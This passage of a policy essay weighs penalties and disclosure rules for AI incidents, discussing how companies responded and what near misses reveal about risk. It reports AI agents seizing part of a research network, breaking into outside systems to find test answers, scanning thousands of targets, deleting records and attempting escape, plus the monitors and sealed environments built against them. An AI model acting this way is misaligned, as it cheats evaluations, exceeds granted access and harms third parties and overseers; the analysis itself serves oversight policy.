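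Anthropic could probably have kept quiet. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler observes that the company responsible held the main evidence and examined it only after an unrelated event. If disclosure cost a developer $50 million in legal fees and lost business, and outsiders had a 5% chance of discovering a concealed incident, concealment would be cheaper unless the penalty for it exceeded $1 billion. California's maximum fine of $1 million would add only $50,000 to the expected cost of concealment.

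That calculation leaves out conscience, loyalty to the victims and the risk that an employee talks. These presumably influenced both companies, but a sounder system would not depend on them. American aviation offers one model, in which leniency for a first offence depends on candour. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days generally avoid a fine or suspension if no accident or crime was involved and they have had no violation in the previous five years.

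In October, a new federal task force on advanced AI, which the FTC's chairman helps lead, told the whole industry to report and fix incidents immediately. Curi's account mentions no penalty for failing to report and no protection for companies that comply.

### Learning or luck

OpenAI and Anthropic changed their practices before any penalty was imposed. OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar system that blocks a model's attempts to escape. It also describes new rules requiring outside testers to confirm before each test that the environment is sealed. Anthropic had also paused some of its riskier training for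 several weeks.

These incidents are the best evidence for letting institutions learn from a recoverable first violation. Engineers discovered weaknesses that earlier precautions had missed. Anthropic had spent the spring strengthening its defences but concedes that this work overlooked tests, especially those run by outside companies. A ruinous penalty for the first incident might have discouraged the search that found the others.

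However, OpenAI's agents had taken control of part of the company's own research network, which would have been reason enough to make the changes even without fear of sanctions. A developer might respond more slowly to a danger that threatened only other people.

When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in simulation, that model took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models' rate is still too high to rely on them without a sealed environment.

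OpenAI's outage in early July is a strong reason not to trust institutions to learn from mild failures. It was a recoverable failure that should have served as a warning, and it came a week before the break-in. The company repaired the damaged service but did not notice what the agents had been doing, and it resumed testing.

On the other reading, the harm was recoverable by luck. The agents were looking for test answers, and Hugging Face had a security team able to catch them. The registry removed the malicious package after an hour. The model that scanned 9,000 targets happened to enter a company whose systems no one's life depended on. Another Claude model deleted records from its target, and the same deletion could have been far worse in a hospital.

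Counting near misses does little to settle how lucky the companies were. If each incident carried an independent probability q of unrecoverable harm, the chance that six would all end safely is

(1 − q)⁶.

Six safe outcomes would still occur about 5% of the time if q were 39%, so they cannot by themselves rule out a very high risk. Showing with the same confidence that q is below 1% would take about 300 comparable incidents, all ending safely and involving models of similar ability. The real risk in 2026 was surely far below 39%, given how narrow the agents' goal was. But that judgement is based on an investigation of what those agents were doing, and it does not apply to a stronger model with a different goal.

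Near misses are therefore more useful for finding causes than for estimating risk. These incidents revealed unmonitored tests, impossible tasks that encouraged cheating, and warnings that never reached the people in charge. An inspector could have found all of these problems before July, and a modest penalty for leaving them uncorrected could have been imposed before any break-in.
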